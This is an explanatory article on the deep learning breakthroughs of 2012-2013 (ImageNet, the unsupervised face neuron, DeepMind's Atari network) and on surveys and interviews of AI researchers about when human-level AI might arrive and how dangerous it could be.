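# Scepticism and alarm among AI researchers about deep learning and general intelligence around 2013

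## What AI researchers had in front of them in 2012 and 2013

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to learn features from data, instead of relying on people to write them by hand. In 2012 and 2013 it began to outperform other methods on tasks in artificial intelligence (AI) for which most researchers had long since dismissed neural networks. Researchers then argued less about the results than about what they meant for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do practically any cognitive task a human can do. Some thought AGI could arrive within decades and might do grave harm. Many saw another wave of hype. Others doubted that AGI was near but still wanted work on its safety to start.

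### Neural networks, and why most of the field had dropped them

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function such as f(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many neurons side by side form a layer, and a network is a stack of layers, each taking the output of the layer below as its input. In a network that names the object in a photograph, the bottom layer receives the pixels and the top layer gives one number for each possible name.

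The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. During training, a program feeds in a labelled photograph, measures how far the answer is from the label, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. This calculation is called backpropagation. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process millions of times with other photographs.

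"Deep" refers to the number of layers in a neural network. When there are several, the lower layers can learn to detect edges and patches of colour, and the higher layers can learn to detect combinations of these, such as an eye or a wheel. Before 2012, vision researchers mostly designed such features themselves and used a learning program only for the last step, naming the object from its features.

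Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall in a new prologue to the reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that backpropagation caused great excitement in the 1980s but then fell short of its advocates' hopes. Networks with many layers should have done best, but they were the hardest to train, and many researchers concluded that nobody could train one from random weights. They also recall that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method who himself warned against hype about it in 2013, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In hindsight, Krizhevsky and his co-authors say, the networks had lacked only labelled data and computing power.

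That history comes from the researchers whose approach won out, but reinforcement learning, a separate branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, had a similar one. TD-Gammon, a neural network from the early 1990s, reached a superhuman level at backgammon this way by playing against itself. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) describe what followed in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and people came to believe that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists then showed that a neural network trained in a closely related way could diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit instead of settling. Most of the field moved to simpler linear methods that had better guarantees. The researchers who gave up on neural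 networks therefore had both experimental and mathematical reasons for doing so.

They also remembered the AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed after promises about AI had come to nothing. Anyone who had worked through those periods had good reason to doubt new promises. In 1955, the founders of the field proposed that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on machine intelligence in one summer. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes how programs that did well in the laboratory then proved useless outside it, the first winter set in, and researchers turned from building a mind to narrower tasks such as vision or speech. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, dates a later winter to the 1990s and early 2000s. That winter followed a short boom in expert systems, programs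 built from rules that engineers had collected from human specialists.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010 an annual contest used part of it, with about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories for training and 150,000 more for the test. Each program could make five guesses per picture. The usual measure was the top-5 error rate, which is the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

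In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-classification contest with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers built on hand-designed features, had 26.2%. The Toronto network had 650,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers, and it trained in five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network without that extra training had an error rate of 18.2% on the validation images, so the lead over the runner-up did not depend on the averaging.

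The winning system could give a still photograph one of 1,000 preset names. Even when it combined seven networks, its first guess was wrong for more than a third of the validation pictures. Naming was its only task, and it needed more than a million labelled examples to learn it. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they still had "many orders of magnitude to go" before matching the part of the human visual system that recognises objects. But they found that bigger networks and longer training kept improving the results, and they expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics cards). By 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three. In 2013 those gains were still a forecast, and what people thought the contest had shown depended heavily on how much they trusted it.

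### Ten million video frames without labels

The need for labels was an obvious weakness, since no one labels everything a child sees. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), at Google and Stanford, had already tried to do without them. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, presented at a conference in 2012, describes how they trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days. The network was an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input from an internal code and so needs no labels.

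The team then looked for a neuron that had learned to respond to faces. They ran 37,000 test images through the network, 13,026 of them faces, and measured how well each neuron separated faces from the other images. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When the team removed the training frames that contained faces and trained the network again, the best neuron scored only 72.5%, which is good evidence that the original network had learned to detect faces from the videos. Other neurons scored 74.8% on cat faces and 76.7% on human bodies, where answering "no" every time would also have scored 64.8%.

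The network was unremarkable as a face detector. To remove the faces for that last experiment, the team used an ordinary detector from a free software library. They also needed labelled images to identify the face neuron, because nothing in the network marks it. The result was interesting because the network had learned to detect faces from unlabelled images, which Le and colleagues compared to a baby who might learn to group faces by seeing many of them.

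The team also gave the network a harder test, sorting ImageNet pictures into 22,000 categories. They started with the features it had learned without labels and trained it further with labels. It got 15.8% right, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result. This was a large relative gain, but the network was still wrong about five times out of six. The same network trained on labels alone reached 13.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the unlabelled pictures. The network was among the largest anyone had built, but the team estimated that the human visual cortex was a million times larger.

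### Seven Atari games

Both of those systems only processed pictures. In December 2013 DeepMind, a British company that Google bought the following year, published a system that also chose actions. It played video games for the Atari 2600, a console from around 1980, and its only inputs were the screen, the score, a signal that the game had ended and the list of possible joystick moves.

The method, Q-learning, rests on one quantity. Q(s, a) is the total future reward a player can expect after making move a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If the move brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, then on average

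Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next possible moves a′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. DeepMind used a neural network to estimate Q from the pixels. The program played, mostly choosing the move with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, and training pushed the left side of the equation towards the right. To avoid the old trouble with divergence, the program stored its last million frames of experience and learned from random samples of them, so that one run of similar moments could not drag the weights off course. No divergence occurred in any of the experiments, though the team had no proof that it never would.

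Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of seven games, using the same design and, apart from one small change for Space Invaders, the same settings. The table gives average scores, except for the human figure, which is a median. The "earlier program" is the better of two that learned from hand-made features.

| Game | Random play | Earlier program | DeepMind's network | Human expert |
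|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The team claimed the best result to date on six of the seven games. The exception was Space Invaders, where an evolutionary method with a hand-built object detector had a higher best score. They also claimed to beat a human expert on three games, though the "expert" had practised each game for about two hours. They called the network's performance on Beam Rider close to human, although its score was a little over half the human's.

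The network's limits were clearest in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Seaquest, where it scored less than a fifth of the human figure. The team attributed these scores to the games' need for a strategy that extends over a long time. The network had little chance of developing one, because its input was four frames, roughly the last quarter of a second of play. Games in which points are rare were harder still. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, still counted Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye among the hardest on the console. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), success across a set of 57 games came only in 2020.

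Researchers at the end of 2013 could interpret these results in two ways. The same basic method had worked on both photographs and joystick control, with little knowledge of either built in, and it seemed to improve with size. But every system did one narrow job, needed either a huge number of labels or a running score, and failed at tasks that required planning.

### What the field thought beforehand: the Asilomar panel

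How researchers read the results depended partly on what they already believed, and we have a fair record of their beliefs from a few years earlier. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Most of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of modifying genes. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng, who later worked on the Google video-frame network, among the participants.

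Horvitz had known I. J. Good, the statistician who first set out the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to improve its own design would quickly become far more capable than people. Horvitz told Khatchadourian that he thought it useful to look into such scenarios even if they seemed crazy or improbable.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" among panel members about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel's long-term group suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely these radical outcomes were. The biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI researchers, the two chairs wrote, openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Panel members still agreed that more research on understanding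 and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly. The chairs did not count who held which view, and a poll did not ask for numbers until 2012 and 2013. Their report was an interim one, and it appeared again in a scholarly book on the subject as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

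There were good reasons for doubt. Nobody fully understood what intelligence was, so nobody could say whether it would grow without limit in a machine, or whether better software would be enough without slowly learning from experience. No programmer had written code that could substantially improve itself. But these gaps in knowledge don't show that an intelligence explosion can't happen.

David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, headed the group on long-term outcomes. He told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty of being safe for fifty years. "That feels like hubris to me," he said. In a blog post, *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) reported a conversation in which McAllester predicted two milestones. The first was computers that people can easily converse with, and the second was an "AI chain reaction", in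 which a computer makes a better version of itself and the process repeats. McAllester would not name a date, but he said the chain reaction could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. In a newspaper interview that the blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes, he called the prospect of such self-improving machines "incredibly dangerous". Fortnow thought the chain reaction would never happen, because people think in ways no computer can.

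McAllester could dissent from his colleagues and still agree that an early intelligence explosion was improbable. He only had to deny that anyone knew enough to rule it out, and a small chance of a catastrophe may be worth some preparation.

Six years later, Selman described the general mood to Khatchadourian as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." By then the subject had become a public quarrel, but his memory fits what he and Horvitz wrote in 2009.

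The people who argued most insistently at the time that AI was dangerous worked outside the field. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Silicon Valley, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published work on the dangers of AI. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded in 2005. It studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

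### How soon, and how dangerous

AAAI had asked its panel to consider both the "nature and timing" of successes in AI and the challenges these would bring for society. The results of 2012 and 2013 bear directly on how soon AGI will come, which is a separate question of technical forecasting. Whether AGI could do grave harm, and whether people should work to prevent that harm before AGI exists, depends on what such a system would do and how well its makers could control it, and a program that plays Breakout provides very little evidence about either.

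Two answers to each question make four positions:

| | Work on safety should begin now | No need for such work yet |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI may come soon** | the alarmed | optimists |
| **AGI is many decades away, or current methods do not lead to it** | concerned sceptics | unconcerned sceptics |

McAllester belongs near the alarmed, though he gave no date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose best-seller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that people and machines would merge, is the best-known optimist of the period. Most of the Asilomar panel are closest to the unconcerned sceptics, though some lean towards concern because they wanted research on verifying complex systems. Bostrom is harder to place, because he rarely made concrete predictions and his argument for early work did not depend on a short timescale. Someone who accepted that argument but thought AGI was a century away would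 be a concerned sceptic.

The line between scepticism and alarm is blurry, since a person can put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 10% and find that either negligible or alarming. A researcher who called deep learning overhyped in 2013 was commenting only on how soon AGI might arrive, so that remark alone doesn't show whether the researcher also thought AGI would be dangerous.

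## What the expert polls of 2012 and 2013 found

Between November 2012 and May 2013, the philosophers Vincent C. Müller and Nick Bostrom asked roughly 550 people who worked on AI or theorised about it how soon human-level machines would arrive and how dangerous they would be. Their best-known results are an even chance of such machines by 2040 to 2050 and a nearly one-in-three chance that the outcome will be bad for humanity. Both are averages across four groups that had little in common and agreed far more about dates than about danger.

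### The four groups

The table uses the labels that Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave to the groups.

| Group | Members | Asked in | Invited | Replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 88 | 43 (49%) |
| AGI | Participants in two joint conferences on AGI in Oxford | December 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) |
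| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | about 250 | 26 (10%) |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 100 | 29 (29%) |
| All | | | 549 | 170 (31%) |

Most of the PT-AI group were theorists, and many of them distrusted large claims about easy progress. Most of the AGI group did technical work, but they firmly believed that the field should return to pursuing general intelligence directly. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. The TOP100 were senior people, older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

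Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and according to *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014), Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had organised the Oxford meetings. Both audiences therefore knew who was writing to them, but most of the Greek and TOP100 researchers probably did not. Müller and Bostrom think the response rates reflect this. As a result, people from the AGI conferences make up 42% of the respondents (72 of 170), and the two conference groups together make up two thirds. People who belonged to more than one group received a single questionnaire, but their reply counted once for each group.

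### An even chance by 2040 or 2050

Müller and Bostrom avoided "AGI" and "singularity" because they wanted a term that nobody already associated with a particular school of thought. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine able to do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

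The definition is loose in other ways too. Luke Muehlhauser gave an example of a tighter one in a review of AI timescales for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, last updated in July 2016. It requires a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Without terms like these, two respondents who name the same year may have very different machines in mind. When AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, repeated the survey in 2016, it changed the definition, partly because its researchers worried that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

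Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then gave the years by which they thought HLMI would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

| Group | 10% (median) | 50% (median) | 90% (median) | 50% (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
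| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The four groups' median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI fall within ten years of one another. The enthusiasts at the AGI conferences were predictably the most optimistic, but only by eight to ten years. The TOP100 group's median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024, then eleven years away, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading researchers thought the whole subject was science fiction.

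Within each group, though, people disagreed widely. The standard deviation of the 50% date was 110 years in the TOP100 group and 166 years in the PT-AI group. The means were later than the medians because nobody could name a year before 2012, while a few people named years centuries away. Two respondents ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28, about one in six, for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. If they had counted "never" as later than any year, the medians would have been the same or later.

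Some of the answers are inconsistent. In an earlier question, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven said "never" when asked about a 50% chance of HLMI, so most of the 30 must have either named a year or skipped that question. Only 4.1% thought robotics would be among the main contributors, although most human professions include many manual jobs. Perhaps respondents were thinking mainly of desk work. The dates are best read as rough impressions, and Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions.

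### Close on dates, far apart on danger

For the other two main questions, respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. In one, they estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30 years, of HLMI's arrival. In the other, they divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The figures below are medians for superintelligence and means for the effects.

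| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
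| All | 10% | 75% | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

Few people in any group expected the very fast jump that an intelligence explosion implies. The TOP100 resembled the Asilomar panel of 2009 in this respect, but gave even odds to superintelligence within a generation of HLMI, much higher than the panel's "overall skepticism" would suggest.

The catastrophe column is where the groups part. The two conference groups gave existential catastrophe 18% and 24%, and the two technical groups gave it 6% and 8%. The overall figure of 18% is therefore mostly a product of who answered. Weighting the technical groups by their numbers gives

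(26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) / 55 ≈ 7%,

and the same sum for the conference groups gives about 22%. If the TOP100 had replied at the rate of the AGI audience, the published average would have been lower even though nobody had changed their mind. The combined figure for bad and extremely bad outcomes, 31% overall, falls to 20% among the technical groups.

The AGI audience may have been so much more worried because they had just spent several days at meetings, one of them devoted to the risks of AGI, and so knew the arguments better than a busy vision researcher did. They may equally have gone to Oxford because they already believed those arguments. They were also more hopeful than the TOP100 that the outcome would be extremely good, and they gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52%, compared with 28% for the TOP100. People who think HLMI will change everything tend to come to conferences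 about it, and a single poll can't separate that tendency from the effect of the talks.

A mean of 7% is still not small for an existential catastrophe, but it doesn't show how many technical researchers were worried. If three of the 29 TOP100 respondents had answered 77% and the other 26 had answered zero, the mean would be the same 8% as if everybody had answered 8%. A median would have helped, but the paper reports only means for this question.

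Müller and Bostrom concluded that the answers were reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence "before it is too late", but they had not asked respondents whether safety work should begin before high-level machine intelligence exists. A respondent who put the chance of catastrophe at 8% might have rejected that conclusion, for example because they thought nobody could do useful safety work on a machine whose design is unknown.

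### What the answers show about neural networks

Before asking when HLMI might arrive, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to it, hoping this would make them think about what HLMI involves. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17.

Cognitive science came top with 47.9%. Algorithms learned from studying the brain had 42.0%, as did integrated cognitive architectures, which combine abilities such as memory and reasoning in a single system. Artificial neural networks followed with 39.6%, faster hardware with 37.3% and large datasets with 35.5%. The Toronto team had combined these last three to win the ImageNet contest. Respondents took all three seriously but did not single any of them out. A completely unknown method was expected to contribute by 32.5%.

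Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups on this question, except that 46% of the AGI group and none of the TOP100 chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software). They also found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. If many respondents had thought that the new networks brought general intelligence closer, those who ticked neural networks should have tended to name earlier years. Müller and Bostrom could easily have missed a weak tendency in 170 replies, but probably not a strong one.

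The poll does not measure how deep learning changed researchers' timescales. Its list of options had "artificial neural networks", a family of methods decades old, rather than deep learning. Each group answered only once, so its answers cannot be compared with earlier ones. The groups were also polled at different times over seven months, and their median 50% dates, in order of asking, were 2048, 2040, 2050 and 2050. The plain explanation for the later dates in the spring is that different kinds of people were answering. The AGI enthusiasts answered in December, and the Greek and TOP100 researchers in the spring. The dates are therefore poor evidence that researchers became more sceptical as news of deep learning spread. DeepMind's Atari paper came out seven months after the last group was asked, so it could not have influenced any of the answers.

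### The people who did not reply

Researchers who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, had less reason to answer a questionnaire about it. Müller and Bostrom anticipated this, and their letter urged people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote talk at the Thessaloniki conference, still refused. He let them quote his reply, in which he called talk of imminent superintelligence misguided and the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time".

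To find out whether the majority who had not responded shared his opinion, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The one from PT-AI gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median, while the two from the TOP100 came out 25 years earlier than theirs. Müller and Bostrom saw no support here for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they acknowledged that three replies were too few for a confident judgement.

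The follow-up had another problem that more replies would not have fixed. Anyone who eventually answered had accepted that it makes sense to put a date on HLMI, and Dreyfus objected to that premise.

Of the 29 TOP100 researchers who replied, about 15 put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 50% or more. Depending on what the 71 who did not reply thought, the share of the whole hundred who held that view could be anywhere from about 15% to about 86%. The true share is surely well inside that range, but we cannot tell where from the poll.

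Even so, the TOP100 are the best sample from the period. Muehlhauser points out that other surveys drew mostly on people who were not AI scientists or who were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or else had no objective rule for choosing whom to ask. Only the TOP100 group avoids all three faults. In 2017 the blog Slate Star Codex complained that the poll as a whole oversampled experts at "weird futurist conferences". Looking only at the TOP100 avoids that problem but leaves just 29 people. They were chosen from a ranking by citations over all years, which favours long careers, so their answers probably tell us little about the younger researchers who were then taking up deep learning.

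### Earlier polls

The table compares Müller and Bostrom's result with those of four earlier polls and shows how each poll worded its target.

| Year | Respondents | Target | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Computing at adult human level | 50 years away (median) |
| 2006 | 123 people at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference | Simulating "every other aspect of human intelligence" | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
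| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing a Turing test, i.e. conversing like a person | 2040 (median for 50%) |
| 2011 | 35 people at an Oxford conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 (median for 50%) |
| 2012–13 | The 170 of Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | 2040 (median for 50%) |

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, published the 1972 poll in 1973. Müller and Bostrom reprint five of its results, on how long human-level computing would take, as percentages: 0 for 5 years, 1 for 10, 17 for 20, 19 for 50 and 25 for more than 50. These add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people. If so, about 40% of those who answered thought human-level computing was more than half a century away. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Computer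 scientists were therefore already disagreeing about the danger at least forty years before 2013.

Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that Michie's 1972 respondents expected human-level AI later than nearly all subsequent groups did, in fifty years rather than thirty to forty. This bears on the sceptics' favourite argument that AI researchers have always promised a breakthrough in twenty years. The extreme optimism that people remember may date from the field's first decade or so, and may also have come mainly from those who made public statements.

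In the 2006 poll, 82% chose either "more than 50 years" or "never". Muehlhauser discounted this apparent scepticism in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). He wrote that many of the voters were college students, and that some may have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness, which many people deny to machines on principle. Other answers from the same day support him. When the organisers asked how soon we would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, only 14% said "never".

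The 2009 and 2011 samples have the opposite bias, because people who attend meetings on human-level AI tend to believe in it. Five of the 35 respondents in 2011 doubted that it would ever come, and the published median excludes them. The dates in these polls go from 2040 to 2050 and back to 2040, with different wording and a different audience each time, and they give no sign that opinion shifted when deep learning arrived.

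### How far had the field come?

In 2012 Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI until 1993, asked people with twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he reports that his own guess was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and that the colleagues he asked at a conference on probabilistic methods roughly agreed.

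At a constant speed, a field that has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years needs another 180 years, and one that has covered 5% needs another 380. Hanson concluded more cautiously that there was probably "at least a century to go", and maybe a great many centuries.

Hanson went on asking people he met how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability. Melanie Mitchell said 5% of the way for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation. In October 2013 Hanson added Wendy Hall, who said less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Claire Cardie, who said 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings replied that programs in his field, which searches for solutions that meet many conditions at once, had already passed human level twenty years earlier. In the table of answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, the first person to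 report acceleration is Aaron Dollar, in 2014, for robotic grasping, which he thought had come less than 1% of the way.

Researchers asked for a date said thirty or forty years, while those asked about progress gave answers that imply centuries. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed nine possible explanations. Some concern Hanson's survey, which had a small sample, was conducted in conversation, and happened to produce answers that matched his own opinion. The subfields he named in 2012 and 2013 also did not include image recognition, where deep learning had just had its great success.

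Other explanations on Grace's list concern how people judge. People asked when a project will be finished tend to imagine the steps and forget the delays, so they name too early a date. When asked about past progress, they are prompted to compare with the record, which is often more accurate. Hanson prefers an explanation of this kind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that people are overconfident about abstract, distant things, and that experienced researchers' sense of how far the field has to go is a better guide.

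Grace also suggested that the two sets of answers might be less contradictory than they look. Researchers may expect a few fast-moving subfields to produce general intelligence without waiting for the rest, or they may picture progress as steady exponential growth and not call that "acceleration". To illustrate the second possibility, suppose the speed of progress doubles every ten years, so the distance covered after t years is proportional to 2^(t/10) − 1. If the first 20 years took a field 5–10% of the way, it would cover the rest in another 30 to 39 years. Counting from 2012, that gives 2042 to 2051, almost exactly the dates in the Müller–Bostrom poll.

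The doubling time is only an illustration, and for it to be right, Hanson's respondents would have had to overlook a fourfold increase in speed over their own careers. But it shows that the choice between decades and centuries depended on a judgement about acceleration, which few people in 2012 had any good way to make. The estimates also varied widely between surveys. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that Hanson's method implies 372 years to human-level AI when applied to his own sample, but 36 when applied to the larger survey of 2016.

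### Should anyone have trusted the dates?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, argued that nobody should expect experts to be good at predicting when AI will arrive. According to research on expertise, people judge well when they do a task repeatedly, can break it into parts and soon learn whether they were right. A forecast of the first human-level machine is about a one-time event, and it may not be possible to check it within the forecaster's lifetime. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that managers can often predict progress that comes from steady work, but not progress that needs a new insight. Many forecasters reasoned that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, without explaining why no new insight would be necessary.

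Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala at MIRI, so their scepticism about forecasts applied to the early dates predicted by their own side as much as to the late dates predicted by others.

They tested their argument on 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would arrive. Forecasters often differed by fifty years. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy, which contradicts the joke that experts always expect AI just before their own death. There was more support for the other old joke, that AI is always about twenty years off, since about a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The paper's most striking claim was that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable.

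That claim rested on a mistake, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Armstrong and Sotala had thought that a column in their spreadsheet recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both the expert and the non-expert group. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and said that the error was found only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

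Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's background. Among AGI researchers, 54% predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, and 8% predicted it would take more than 75 years, compared with 23%. The data are sparse and come from public statements, which people who expect AI soon are more likely to make. Still, they agree with the Müller–Bostrom poll, in which the AGI audience was also the most optimistic group. The corrected figures do not affect the general argument about poor feedback, but they no longer support the idea that knowing the field makes no difference to the date a person predicts.

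Muehlhauser suggested that when people have no idea when a technology will come, they may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path to it and anything later seems overconfident. The median 50% dates of all four groups fall within that range, at 27 to 37 years after the poll, so they might be similar because the groups shared this habit of guessing. He still thought the answers carried some information, because the experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but did not.

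Experts have also erred by being too cautious. In MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* Muehlhauser recalls that in 1989 participants in the world computer chess championship guessed when a program would beat the human champion, which happened in 1997. Of the 43 guesses, 13 were too early, one was right, and 29 were either too late or "never". Simply extrapolating the steady rise in chess programs' strength would have come very close to the correct year. Muehlhauser knew of no measure for general intelligence that rose as predictably and on which a high enough score would clearly show that a machine had it.

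Muehlhauser thought it unreasonable to be 70% sure that AI was less than 30 years away, and equally unreasonable to be 70% sure that it was more than 100 years away. The median answers of all four groups in the Müller–Bostrom poll fall within those limits. An estimate that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in 2009 falls outside them. He told Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who expected self-improving AI within one to ten decades, that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to him.

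## What individual researchers wrote when asked about risk, 2011 to 2013

Müller and Bostrom published numbers without respondents' names or reasons. Alexander Kruel, a blogger with no academic post, had been emailing researchers since 2011 to ask for their views on AI and its risks, and their reasons. Under the screen name XiXiDu, he posted the replies with the researchers' names on LessWrong, a community blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the interviews to 2011–2013. AI Impacts, in *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), counted 37 respondents. Among those who gave a full set of dates for human-level AI, the medians were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Most respondents thought it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction.

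### The questions

Kruel wrote to researchers with many citations, to people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and to anyone his readers suggested. He first wrote to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, after asking LessWrong readers to help with the letter, but Minsky never replied.

In the early emails, researchers were asked for the three dates and for the probability of human extinction from "badly done AI", which meant AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. They were also asked how likely a human-level machine was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and whether people should work out how to make AI "provably friendly" before building it.

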